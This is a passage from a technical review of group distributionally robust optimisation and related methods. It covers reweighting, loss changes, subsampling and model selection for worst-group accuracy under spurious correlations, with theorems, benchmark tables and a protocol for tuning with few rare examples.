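The √ε bound is for squared loss, whereas the 2019 experiments used a classification loss. For the logistic loss, Zhai and colleagues proved that a reweighted linear model still converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, provided that the example weights converge to positive values. They could not extend this result to wide networks trained without a penalty, because the parameters of such a network grow without limit and it stops behaving like a linear model.

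With a penalty, they proved that a wide network whose training loss is below ε gives the same label as a certain max-margin model that ignores the example weights. The result covers only inputs on which the max-margin model's score is larger than a constant times 1/√(−ln 2ε). This threshold falls very slowly as training loss decreases, from 0.51 times the constant at a loss of 0.01 to 0.34 times at 0.0001. The images that reweighting is meant to help may well have scores below the threshold, where the two models could still disagree.

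The penalty in these theorems also differs from ordinary weight decay. It pulls the parameters towards their starting values instead of towards zero, so in a pretrained network it would keep them close to the pretrained weights.

In the doctoral thesis *Contextures*, Zhai (2025) repeats the conclusion that reweighting usually does not work as expected when the data distribution changes. The thesis covers the same line of theory, so it isn't independent evidence.

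### Memorising the rare examples

If every reweighting method ends at the same model, we still need to explain why that model does badly on rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues argued in their 2020 follow-up that training a large model tends to produce a solution that memorises as few training examples as possible. Relying on a spurious feature can require less memorisation than relying on the right one.

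They first varied the model's size while giving every group equal total weight in the loss. On CelebA they trained ResNet10 networks with widths from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds they passed the images through a frozen ResNet18, computed up to 10,000 random features from its output, and trained a linear classifier on those. They used the same kind of random features for simulated data.

| Data | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
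|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| | Large enough to fit all the data | 0% | Above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| | Large enough to fit all the data | 0% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulation | Best small model | Above 0% | 28.5% |
| | Very large | 0% | About 55% |

Average test error, by contrast, was lower for the larger models. Someone choosing a model size by average accuracy would therefore have chosen one that did badly on the worst group.

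#### The simulation

The simulated data let us count how much memorisation each solution needs. Each of the 3,000 training examples has a label and an attribute, each +1 or −1, and the two agree in 90% of the examples. Each example also has 100 core features, each equal to the label plus noise with variance 100, and 100 spurious features, each equal to the attribute plus noise with variance 1.

Averaging 100 features divides the standard deviation of the noise by ten. The average of the core features is then the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and its sign matches the label about 84% of the time. The average of the spurious features has noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign almost always matches the attribute. A model that uses the core features therefore has to memorise the roughly 475 examples where noise flips the sign, while a model that uses the spurious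 features has to memorise only the 300 where the attribute and label disagree.

This count is only a rough guide to what a network does, but it fits the results when Sagawa and colleagues varied the data. They found two properties that make large models worse on the rare groups:

- **The share of examples in which attribute and label agree.** When they lowered it to 50%, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small one. The spurious features would then leave 1,500 examples to memorise.
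- **How clear the spurious features are compared with the core features.** Large models did worse than small ones only when the spurious features were at least as clear as the core ones.

With pure noise in place of the spurious features, a large model again had the lowest worst-group error. Size was therefore harmful only when the data contained a spurious feature that helped predict the label.

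#### The theorem

Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this account for a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. In high dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. The classifier can therefore memorise an example by putting weight along that example's noise vector, which barely changes the predictions for other examples.

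Memorising an example in this way adds to the squared length of the parameter vector. For a classifier that ignores the core feature, the squared length of the shortest solution grows with the number of minority examples, those whose attribute and label disagree. For one that ignores the spurious feature, it grows with the total number of examples, because noise in the core feature makes that feature unreliable in every group. The max-margin classifier points in the same direction as the shortest parameter vector that separates the data with a fixed margin, so it favours the spurious feature when the minority is small enough.

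Under the theorem's conditions, the worst-group error of a sufficiently overparameterised classifier is at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing. With unlimited data and no noise features, a reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below one quarter.

The theorem requires an extreme imbalance, with the minority making up at most one example in 2,001. The minority must also contain at least 100 examples, so the training set must have more than 200,000. In Waterbirds the minority is about 5% of the training images, a hundred times the permitted share. The theorem shows that the mechanism can occur, but the evidence that it occurs in real networks comes from the experiments. Sagawa and colleagues also note that a network may prefer a spurious feature for other reasons, such as the right feature being more complex to compute.

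#### Discarding data instead of reweighting it

If the memorisation account is right, removing common examples should work better than giving them less weight. Reweighting keeps every example, so the model still has to fit each one, whereas subsampling reduces the number that a model using the core features would have to memorise.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this by discarding examples at random until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training data and 4.6% of Waterbirds. On CelebA, a large model trained on the subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the data with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. With subsampling, larger models did better on both measures. Byrd and Lipton had also found that discarding examples from one class permanently changed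 a network's predictions, whereas reweighting did not.

Subsampled models were also fairly insensitive to the strength of the L2 penalty, whereas reweighted models needed a strong one. This supports the idea that a strong penalty compensates for a problem with reweighting and that not every method needs it.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that reweighting has a lasting effect only if something prevents a near-perfect fit. Nobody has proved that strong weight decay improves worst-group accuracy in a network like ResNet50. In the example with two inputs, the strong penalty made every training prediction worse than the weak one did. Reweighting reduced the strong penalty's effect on the rare input, but the error there was still 0.17, compared with 0.002 under the weak penalty. Any advantage of the strong penalty has to appear on new data, which the example does not include.

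The memorisation account offers a plausible explanation of the advantage in the 2019 results. Memorising examples takes large parameters, which strong weight decay penalises. If group DRO also gives the rare examples a high weight, training has to reduce their loss, and learning the core feature may do that with a smaller penalty than memorising them. The theorem in the follow-up does not cover a large model under a strong penalty, because it compares a model that can memorise with one that can't.

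The assumptions also exclude much of what practitioners do. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their models are linear or very wide, and that they train for a very long time without early stopping. Very wide networks of this kind hardly change their features during training, but ordinary networks work well in large part because their features do change. Even the 300-epoch runs on Waterbirds may have been too short for the limit to apply.

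The theorems are therefore compatible with group DRO being useful in practice, where training is finite. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping can make methods like group DRO better than ERM on some easy tasks. They doubt that it helps much in real applications, and cite benchmarks in which reweighting methods did little better than ERM even when stopped early.

### Changing the loss so that the weights last

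Wang and colleagues argue that the fault lies with the loss function, not with overparameterisation. The logistic loss falls exponentially as the score rises, which is why a weight only shifts the score by a fixed amount. They replaced this tail with one that falls as a power of the score, roughly 1/z^α for large z. A weight then has a different effect:

w/z^α = 1/(z/w^(1/α))^α.

With α = 1, a weight of 256 is equivalent to dividing the score by 256. This matters as much for a score of 500 as for a score of 5, so the weight keeps its effect however long training lasts.

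They proved that gradient descent on this loss, with a linear model and separable data, converges in direction to a classifier that depends on the weights. They then studied two classes, the larger with τ times as many training examples as the smaller, and balanced test data. With α = 1 and weights of about τ³ on the smaller class, the test error approaches zero under suitable conditions as the sample grows. Reweighting with the ordinary loss would produce the max-margin classifier, which has a test error of at least one eighth in the same setting.

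A rough calculation explains the cube, which is surprising because the usual weight for this imbalance would be τ. In very high dimensions the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier's scores on them are constrained by a fixed sum of squares. Minimising the sum of wᵢ/zᵢ under this constraint makes each score proportional to the cube root of its weight. Each example also pulls the classifier towards its own class in proportion to its score. If the smaller class has a tenth as many examples, each must pull ten times as hard for the two classes to have equal influence, which requires a weight of 1,000.

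Wang and colleagues also tested the loss in neural networks, on CelebA and on an unbalanced set of small photographs. The loss consistently did better than reweighted cross-entropy, by up to 9% in test accuracy. The theory is again for linear models, and it covers data with classes of unequal size but no spurious feature.

#### Giving rare groups a larger margin

*Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) keeps the exponential loss but multiplies the score z inside it by a factor f_g, which the user sets for each group g. The loss for an example in that group is then e^(−f_g z). With a smaller f_g, the model needs a higher score to reach the same loss. Like the weight in the power-law loss, this factor rescales the score, and its effect does not fade as scores grow.

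For a class of networks that includes standard ReLU networks without bias terms, the paper proves that long training leads towards a solution of a constrained problem. The problem is to make the parameters as small as possible while giving every example in group g a margin of at least 1/f_g. The solution is guaranteed only to meet the first-order conditions for an optimum, so it may not be the best one. When the groups are the classes themselves, the paper's error bound suggests setting f_g in proportion to the square root of the group's size. A class with a hundredth as many examples as another would then need ten times the margin. When there is a spurious correlation, the paper finds that the best setting also depends on how informative the two kinds of features are, so f_g needs tuning.

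Worst-group accuracy was similar to that of group DRO, whose figures Lu and colleagues took from the 2019 paper.

| Dataset | Group DRO, no strong penalty | Tempering, no strong penalty | Group DRO, strong penalty | Tempering, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 88.3% | 89.1% | 88.9% | 90.1% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | 91.4% | 89.5% |
| MultiNLI | 77.7% | 75.9% | Not reported | Not reported |

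The group DRO figures without a strong penalty come from early-stopped runs, and early stopping is itself a form of regularisation. Most of the differences are also small compared with the sampling error of these test sets. The table therefore shows that tempering is a workable alternative, but not that it is better.

#### The cost to the common groups

Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime*, calculated how much accuracy the majority group loses when the minority group gets a larger margin. They studied linear classifiers that fit all the training data, with more parameters than the square of the number of examples. Their data have a core feature and a spurious feature that agrees with the label in the majority group but not in the minority group.

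Their method raises the target score for minority examples, so the classifier fits different targets from ERM, which puts the method outside the class that Zhai and colleagues analysed. The upper and lower error bounds match apart from constants. When the two features are equally strong, the error in each group is roughly e^(−Ck), which falls as k rises. C depends on the strength of the features and the number of parameters, and k depends on the group sizes and the targets.

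The table gives k for 190 majority and 10 minority examples, the numbers in one of their simulations.

| Target scores | k, majority group | k, minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for both groups | 180.5 | 0.5 |
| In inverse proportion to group size | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The adjustment makes k 19 times larger for the minority and 19 times smaller for the majority. In this model, improving the result for the worst group lowers average accuracy, and Lai and Muthukumar leave open whether a different kind of method could avoid this.

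Adding an L2 penalty changed the constants in the bounds but not how the error depends on group sizes, targets or the number of parameters. In the simulations, a stronger penalty lowered the worst-group error, but in the theory the adjusted targets account for most of the improvement. This is consistent with the group DRO experiments, because group DRO does not adjust the targets and its weights have no lasting effect without the penalty.

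### Whether large models are to blame

Lu and colleagues claim that their results refute the memorisation hypothesis. They trained ResNet10 networks of different widths on CelebA. The best worst-group accuracy was 85.0% with ordinary reweighting, at width 20, and 86.7% with tempering, at width 100. Larger models therefore helped once tempering gave the rare groups a larger margin.

This evidence is weaker than the claim. The difference is 1.7 points on a test set with 180 blond men, and each result is an average of two runs. Each run also stopped at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy, whereas the follow-up by Sagawa and colleagues reported fully trained models.

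Lu and colleagues also use the memorisation account to explain tempering. Demanding a larger margin on rare examples makes them harder to memorise, so using the core feature becomes the easier solution. For the setting of the 2020 theorem, they proved that a suitable choice of f_g brings the worst-group error below one half, whereas it is at least two thirds with ERM and reweighting. The result shows that large models need not fail on rare groups, and it supports the memorisation account of why they do under ordinary training.

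Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) also defend large models, arguing in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation* that a large network trained with ERM learns good features and that its bias towards the common groups lies mostly in the final classification layer. In plots of the learned features, images from the same group clustered reasonably well. The scores of different groups were also shifted by consistent amounts, which a later correction could remove.

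Menon and colleagues tested two corrections, retraining only the final layer and changing the score at which the model switches from one label to the other. The second uses a different threshold for each value of the attribute, so it needs the attribute, or a prediction of it, for every new image. Both were competitive with methods that change the whole training process. They also found that larger models with a correction could improve worst-group as well as average performance.

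This result limits what we can conclude from the theory of memorisation. In the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues, the features are given, and training determines which ones the classifier uses. The earlier layers of a deep network may likewise supply both kinds of features, with the last layer determining which are used. If so, strongly regularising the whole network would be one way to fix a problem that is mainly in the last layer.

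### When a penalty makes the shortcut worse

These theories mostly concern methods that favour the rare groups. Under ERM, a penalty can increase a model's dependence on a spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved this for linear regression in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They measured the dependence by replacing the core part of an input with an unrelated one, for example replacing a boat on a blue background with a truck, and calculating the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero if the model ignores the background.

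With more examples than parameters and no penalty, the expected value is zero. It rises as the penalty increases from zero. A small case with one core feature and one spurious feature shows why. Suppose both have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, the target equals the core feature, and there is unlimited data. An L2 penalty of strength λ gives these coefficients:

| λ | Core coefficient | Spurious coefficient | Spurious divided by core |
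|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.88 |

The penalty is on squared coefficients, so two moderate coefficients are penalised less than a single large one. The model therefore spreads its weight over both features, even though only one determines the target. At very high penalties the spurious coefficient falls again, and so does Bombari and Mondelli's measure, but only because all the outputs shrink. A classifier that uses only the sign of the output would depend increasingly on the spurious feature, since the ratio of the spurious coefficient to the other keeps rising towards 0.9.

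Bombari and Mondelli also proved that, with enough data and a further condition on the core features, the penalty λ with the lowest average test loss lies in the range where dependence on the spurious feature still rises with λ. Some dependence is useful if the test data contain the same correlation as the training data. Choosing λ by average test loss can therefore favour a model that relies on the spurious feature.

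Overparameterisation has a similar effect in their analysis. They studied linear regression on a very large number of random nonlinear features. Its predictions approach those of an ordinary linear regression with an added penalty, even when the user sets the penalty to zero. In one of their experiments, with 2,000 examples and tanh as the nonlinear function, this hidden penalty was about 0.05. Large models can therefore learn spurious correlations under ERM without explicit weight decay.

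Bombari and Mondelli analysed ERM, where nothing offsets the spurious feature's advantage on most of the data, so their result does not contradict the advice to use strong weight decay with group DRO. It agrees with the 2019 experiments, in which a strong penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy. Group DRO gives more weight to the examples that contradict the shortcut, and the penalty lets that weight affect the trained model. No theorem yet gives the value of λ at which this benefit outweighs the harm.

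## Selecting a model with few examples of the rare group

Choosing the penalty and stopping time by worst-group accuracy on validation data (examples set aside from training) requires group labels for that data too, and enough examples of each group to measure its accuracy. Rare groups often have too few examples for this.

### The validation data behind the 2019 results

In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose the weight decay, the stopping epoch and the adjustment for group size. The epoch alone can matter a great deal. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) reports that group DRO's worst-group accuracy peaks early in training and then declines, so a user who cannot identify the peak may stop at the wrong epoch.

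The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, a random fifth of the available training photographs. Sagawa and colleagues balanced its backgrounds, as they did in the test set, so it has 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. With the training proportions, it would have had about 14. They balanced the backgrounds to compare methods under stable settings, and warned that a skewed validation set would make tuning harder and noisier.

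They also changed the standard MultiNLI split, cutting the training set from about 90% of the examples to 50%. They put 20% in the validation set, which gave the smallest group roughly 600 validation examples. They could not create more photographs of blond men for CelebA, so they kept its official split.

The Waterbirds gains therefore show what group DRO can achieve when tuning is unusually easy. In practice, someone with 189 labelled photographs of waterbirds on land would probably train on most of them, leaving fewer for tuning.

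### How noisy a worst-group estimate is

If a model's true accuracy on a group is p, its measured accuracy on n examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The table gives this error for an accuracy of 85%, along with the chance that validation accuracy ranks two models correctly, assuming their mistakes are independent. The accuracies for this comparison come from the 2019 Waterbirds results: 60.0% for ordinary ERM, 84.6% for group DRO with strong weight decay, and 90.5% after the adjustment for group size.

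| Rare validation images | Standard error at 85% | Ranks 84.6% above 60.0% | Ranks 90.5% above 84.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 points | 50% | 24% |
| 14 | 9.5 points | 90% | 57% |
| 133 | 3.1 points | Nearly 100% | 91% |

In the remaining cases, the models tie or the worse one scores higher. Fourteen images are usually enough to detect that group DRO works at all, but not to tune it. Two models tested on the same images tend to make some of the same mistakes, so real comparisons are somewhat easier than this.

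Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the minimum of several noisy numbers. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time in each of four groups. The lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 82% with 133 validation examples per group, and about 75% with 14. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) describes the same problem in measures of disparity between groups. Bootstrapping (recomputing the measure on random resamples of the data) is the usual remedy for uncertainty, but it adds sampling noise of its own. Dropping the small groups removes their noise but leaves out the people the measurement was meant to protect.

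Choosing the best of many models, however, biases the estimate upward. Suppose 20 configurations all have a true accuracy of 85% on a single rare group, and their mistakes are independent. With 133 validation images, the best one scores just over 90% on average. With 14 images, it scores about 99% on average, and there is an 89% chance that at least one configuration gets every image right. Real configurations share many mistakes, so the bias is smaller in practice.

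The two errors can partly cancel. If all four groups have only 14 examples, the highest worst-group accuracy among the 20 configurations averages about 88%. But most datasets have only one or two small groups, so the downward error is small and the selected configuration's score is usually too high.

Experiments with small validation sets have given mixed results. Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds and CelebA validation sets to a tenth and a twentieth of their size, and Just Train Twice still reached high worst-group accuracy. But in Ghosal and Li's comparison, the same method lost more than ten points on Waterbirds with 5% of the validation labels. A twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set contains only about seven waterbirds on land. At 85% accuracy, the standard error is therefore 13 points, and the result may depend largely on which seven are included.

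### Tuning on average accuracy instead

Average accuracy is much less noisy than worst-group accuracy because it uses every validation example. Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Shaky Prepend*, advise that with little data, tuning on the overall loss is often more reliable than tuning on the worst group's loss. Their evidence comes from simulations of multi-group learning, which aims to do nearly as well on every group as the best model for that group alone.

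With a strong spurious correlation, following this advice can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy. When Liu and colleagues tuned by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA fell sharply for Just Train Twice and for two other methods that don't use group labels in training. A model can raise its average accuracy by relying on the shortcut, so even a precise estimate of the average measures the wrong quantity. If the Waterbirds validation set had the same group proportions as the training set, average accuracy would favour the ordinary ERM model (97.3%) over group DRO with strong weight decay (96.6%), however large the validation set was.

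A compromise is to select on the average over groups, which penalises the shortcut because it gives the rare groups equal weight, and which varies less than the minimum. It can still be too noisy if the rare groups are tiny. Yang and colleagues and *Simple data balancing* both tested selection without any group labels.

### A test with two rare validation images

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested group DRO and several alternatives under conditions closer to those of a small medical project. They built eight two-class datasets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. Every rare group made up 1% of the data, or eight training images and two validation images. The spurious correlation was equally strong in the training and validation data.

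The eight datasets were two versions each of four tasks:

- **Squares:** judge the brightness of a small square in a synthetic image, where the brightness of the background misleads.
- **Smiling:** recognise smiling faces from CelebA, where the opacity of an added watermark misleads.
- **Blond:** recognise blond hair in CelebA, where gender misleads.
- **Camelyon17:** detect cancer in tissue images, where the colour difference between two hospitals misleads.

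In the symmetric version, the misleading feature matched the label in 98% of the examples in each class, which left two rare groups. In the asymmetric version, one class was evenly split on that feature and only the other had a rare group. A ninth dataset, Follicles, contains microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, which usually but not always differ in size. Delzer and Bender kept this natural correlation between size and stage. The smallest group had 93 training images.

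They first trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, from random weights with ERM, and kept the epoch with the best overall validation accuracy. On symmetric Squares, the chosen model had 97.5% validation accuracy but 1.8% worst-group test accuracy.

They then applied group DRO to this biased network, instead of using group DRO from the start. They tried five values of weight decay between 0.01 and 1.0, and 0.1 usually worked best. They kept the epoch with the highest validation accuracy averaged over the groups. When a rare group has two images, one changed prediction moves that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over four groups by 12.5.

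Delzer and Bender ran the experiment once with the true group labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes a heat map of the parts of each image that influenced the network, then clusters similar maps. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they mostly marked the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. Even then, they obtained adequate labels for only five of the nine datasets. They had no success with Blond, where the clusters often followed the colour of the background instead of gender.

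The table shows test accuracy before and after group DRO.

| Dataset | Group average, before | True labels | SpRAy labels | Worst group, before | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 61.3% | 64.2% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 49.0% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 77.1% | 76.8% | 12.0% | 58.8% | 56.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 56.3% | 59.6% | 7.3% | 4.8% | 40.8% |
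| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 64.0% | – | 1.0% | 42.7% | – |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 73.0% | – | 38.2% | 39.4% | – |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 77.2% | – | 40.6% | 43.0% | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 72.6% | – | 9.2% | 53.9% | – |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.0% | 77.0% | 42.1% | 75.6% | 38.6% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 48.1% | 66.7% | 59.3% |

With true labels, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 22% to 48% on average over the nine datasets. So it can help even with eight rare training images, although most of the resulting models would still be unusable. The two gains on Blond are negligible, since they amount to two and four more photographs classified correctly out of the rare group's 165 test photographs.

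The process was unstable, as the symmetric Smiling result shows. Only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one rare group belonged there, and only 58% of those it assigned to the other did. Yet group DRO reached 40.8% with these labels and 4.8% with the correct ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to the validation data, since two images per rare group are too few to identify the better model.

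Selection failed most clearly for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have many more settings to tune. P-ClArC removes the misleading feature's direction from the network's internal features, and RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to that direction. On asymmetric Blond, validation accuracy was higher when P-ClArC was applied near the network's input, but a middle layer did best on the test data. On Follicles, changing only how P-ClArC computes the direction would have raised the test average from 76.6% to 81.1%, but selecting by validation accuracy did not pick that model. For RR-ClArC on Follicles with SpRAy labels, Delzer and Bender found no meaningful relationship between validation and test accuracy among the 20 configurations with the best validation scores.

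Group DRO's results were more consistent, which the paper attributes to the method's small hyperparameter search. With only five values of weight decay, there are fewer chances to find a model that gets two particular images right by luck. The model still had to be chosen from hundreds of epochs, though, so luck could affect these results too.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation did best overall, with the highest group average on six of the nine datasets. It generates altered training images and asks a teacher to label them. Delzer and Bender used a model trained on unbiased data as the teacher, in place of a human expert, so this method had information that group DRO did not. Group DRO was also disadvantaged because it started from a network that already fitted most of the training sets perfectly, so there was little training loss left for it to reduce. The study is therefore better evidence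 about selecting models with scarce data than about how the methods rank. It covers one architecture and gives no measure of variation between runs.

### How the smallest group limits tuning

Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, proved a bound that covers training and tuning together. They consider a version of group DRO with two settings, the weight decay λ and a penalty η that keeps the group weights close to equal. Their method adjusts such settings continuously to reduce the worst group's validation loss, instead of trying a list of values.

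Let n_train and n_val be the sizes of the smallest group in the training and validation sets, m the number of groups, and k the number of tuned settings. In simplified form, with high probability, the chosen model's true worst-group loss exceeds that of any fixed reference model by at most the sum of these terms:

- O(√(log m / n_train)) + O(√(log m / n_val)), for the error in measuring group losses;
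- the minimum over the settings of O(λ + η) + O(1/(λη n_train)), for the trade-off between too much regularisation and too little;
- O(√(k log ρ / n_val)), for the risk of overfitting the validation data, where ρ measures how sharply the trained model can change when the settings change.

The bound does not depend on the total size of the validation set, so adding a thousand landbirds on land would not improve it. Reducing the number of waterbirds on land from 133 to 14, however, would make both validation terms about three times as large. The number of configurations in a grid search matters less than the number of rare examples, because the corresponding term grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of configurations. Going from 10 configurations to 1,000 multiplies that term by only 1.7.

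The middle term also suggests using stronger weight decay for smaller groups. For a fixed η, its two parts balance when λ is proportional to 1/√n_train, so a group a quarter of the size would need about twice the decay. This is only a tendency in an upper bound, so λ still needs tuning.

The proof assumes that the loss is convex, bounded and changes at a limited rate, that the regularisation is strongly convex, and that the validation set is independent of the training set. The main result is for a linear classifier on fixed inputs. An extension treats a network's earlier layers as settings tuned on the validation data, but k would then include millions of weights. The proof also requires η to stay above a positive minimum, so it does not cover the 2019 version of group DRO, which has no such penalty (η = 0).

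Even where it applies, the bound is too loose to give a sample size. In the full theorem for one tuned setting, the last term is at least 40M/√n_val, where M is the largest possible loss and n_val is the number of examples in the smallest validation group. With 133 examples this is 3.5M, which exceeds the largest possible loss. The term can drop below M only if that group has more than about 1,600 examples.

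Shen and colleagues also tested the method in neural networks, on a version of CelebA where blond men wear glasses only in the test data. Worst-group accuracy was 77.0% with their version of group DRO and 59.2% with ordinary group DRO. But their method also trains the network's features on the validation images, so the gain does not come from better tuning alone, and the validation set can no longer serve as an independent check. A further version, based on Jo and colleagues' hierarchical method, reached 82.8% when it learned the limits on movement within each group and 82.5% when the researchers set them by grid search.

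### A protocol for selection

The following steps reduce the risk of choosing a model, or a method, by luck.

1. **Keep a final test set apart.** Set it aside before any tuning, use it once, and report its worst-group accuracy instead of the winning validation score. Changing the settings after seeing the test result turns the test set into a second validation set.
2. **Count the rare examples first.** At an accuracy of about 85%, a ten-point difference between two models is two standard errors with about 100 examples of the rare group, and a five-point difference with about 400. A hundred in the validation set and another hundred in the test set is a reasonable minimum. If labelling is expensive, label more of the rare group and leave the common ones alone.
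3. **Give every method the same tuning budget.** Count every choice, including the stopping epoch. In the 2019 comparison on the image datasets, the adjustment for group size gave group DRO eight combinations of settings, against three for ERM and reweighting, even though Sagawa and colleagues tuned it at only one value of λ to keep the comparison fair.
4. **Repeat the best configurations with several seeds.** Choose by the average over seeds, so that one lucky run doesn't win. More seeds can't correct for an unrepresentative validation set, because every run uses the same images. Repeating the split between training and validation data tests for that.
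5. **Report an interval for every group, with its number of examples.** For small groups, a Wilson interval is better than the usual two standard errors, which can extend past 100%. For 113 correct answers out of 133, the 95% interval runs from 78% to 90%. For 12 out of 14, it runs from 60% to 96%.

When there are too few rare examples to meet the minimum, cross-validation makes better use of them. If 70 rare examples are split into five parts and each part serves once as validation data, all 70 contribute to the choice of settings instead of 14. The standard error at 85% accuracy falls from 9.5 points to about 4.3, but each configuration needs five training runs. Group DRO's results in Delzer and Bender's study suggest that keeping the list of configurations short also helps.

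Another option is to train fewer parameters and do without the labelled validation set. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) describes a method that retrains only the final layer with group DRO. With 5% of the group labels, the rare group had seven examples. The researchers used all of them for retraining and selected the model by its worst-group accuracy on those same examples. They raised weight decay to 10 to prevent overfitting, and cut the batch size to four so that no batch would contain the same rare image twice. The method still performed well. Selecting a model on its own training examples would fail for a whole ResNet50 at standard settings, because it fits every training image.

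## Comparing the result with cheaper methods

Group DRO with strong weight decay takes a lot of labelling and compute, because it needs a group label for every training example and a full training run for each combination of weight decay, learning rate and stopping time in the search. Simpler methods can use the same labels, for example by discarding examples until the groups are equal in size, or by refitting only the last layer of an ordinary network. These methods do about as well as group DRO on most of the standard datasets.

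### Balancing the data

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. Besides ERM, Just Train Twice and group DRO, they tested subsampling and reweighting, each either by class or by group.

Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method on each dataset, and ran each combination five times. They chose the settings and the epoch by worst-group validation accuracy. Weight decay could range from 0.0001 to 1, so strong decay was available to every method. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

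| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Reweighting classes | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Subsampling classes | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
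| Subsampling groups | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO has the best average, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets it averages 81.3%, the same as reweighting groups and slightly below the 82.2% for subsampling groups. MultiNLI is also the only dataset where a significance test found a significant difference between group DRO and the other two methods that use group labels.

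ERM did far better here than in the 2019 comparison, where it scored 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues had also chosen ERM's weight decay and stopping epoch by worst-group validation accuracy, so the difference probably comes from the wider search over learning rates and batch sizes. Group DRO's lead over ERM on Waterbirds shrank from 28 points to 1.6, which is less than the variation between runs. Just Train Twice also lost most of its advantage and clearly beat ERM only on CivilComments.

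Group DRO's best run used strong weight decay (λ = 1) on Waterbirds, but λ was only 0.001 on the two text datasets and 0.0001 on CelebA. On CelebA, a low learning rate and stopping after about 15 of the 60 epochs were enough. Strong decay mattered more for the other methods on that dataset. The five best settings for ERM and the five best for reweighting groups all used λ = 0.1. In 2019, ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA had been only 37.8% with the same λ and a tenth of the learning rate.

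Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI, because negation words appear in only a small part of the data. Subsampling keeps 9,126 of the 206,175 sentence pairs, discarding most of what the model could learn about the task. Group DRO can produce a milder mixture of the groups.

#### Training time, selection and regularisation

The next table shows averages over the four datasets. The second column gives worst-group accuracy when the model is chosen by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels for validation. The third column includes only weakly regularised models, with λ = 0.0001 and no early stopping.

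| Method | Full search | Selected by average accuracy | Weak regularisation | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 64.1% | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% | 64.2% | 74 |
| Reweighting classes | 76.2% | 63.1% | 69.7% | 39 |
| Subsampling classes | 69.6% | 45.2% | 61.1% | 19 |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4% | 61.2% | 66.4% | 33 |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8% | 68.4% | 77.3% | 5 |
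| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 70.2% | 39 |

Group labels helped more with model selection than with training. Every method lost between 10 and 24 points when the validation set had no group labels. If the training set lacked them, the best available method was reweighting classes, which scored only 4.3 points below group DRO. Someone who can label only part of the data should therefore start with the validation set.

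Under weak regularisation, subsampling groups lost 1.5 points of worst-group accuracy, while group DRO lost 10.3. This agrees with the theory that the effect of reweighting fades once a network fits its training data, while the effect of subsampling persists. Because subsampling is less sensitive to regularisation, it needs a smaller hyperparameter search, and Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first.

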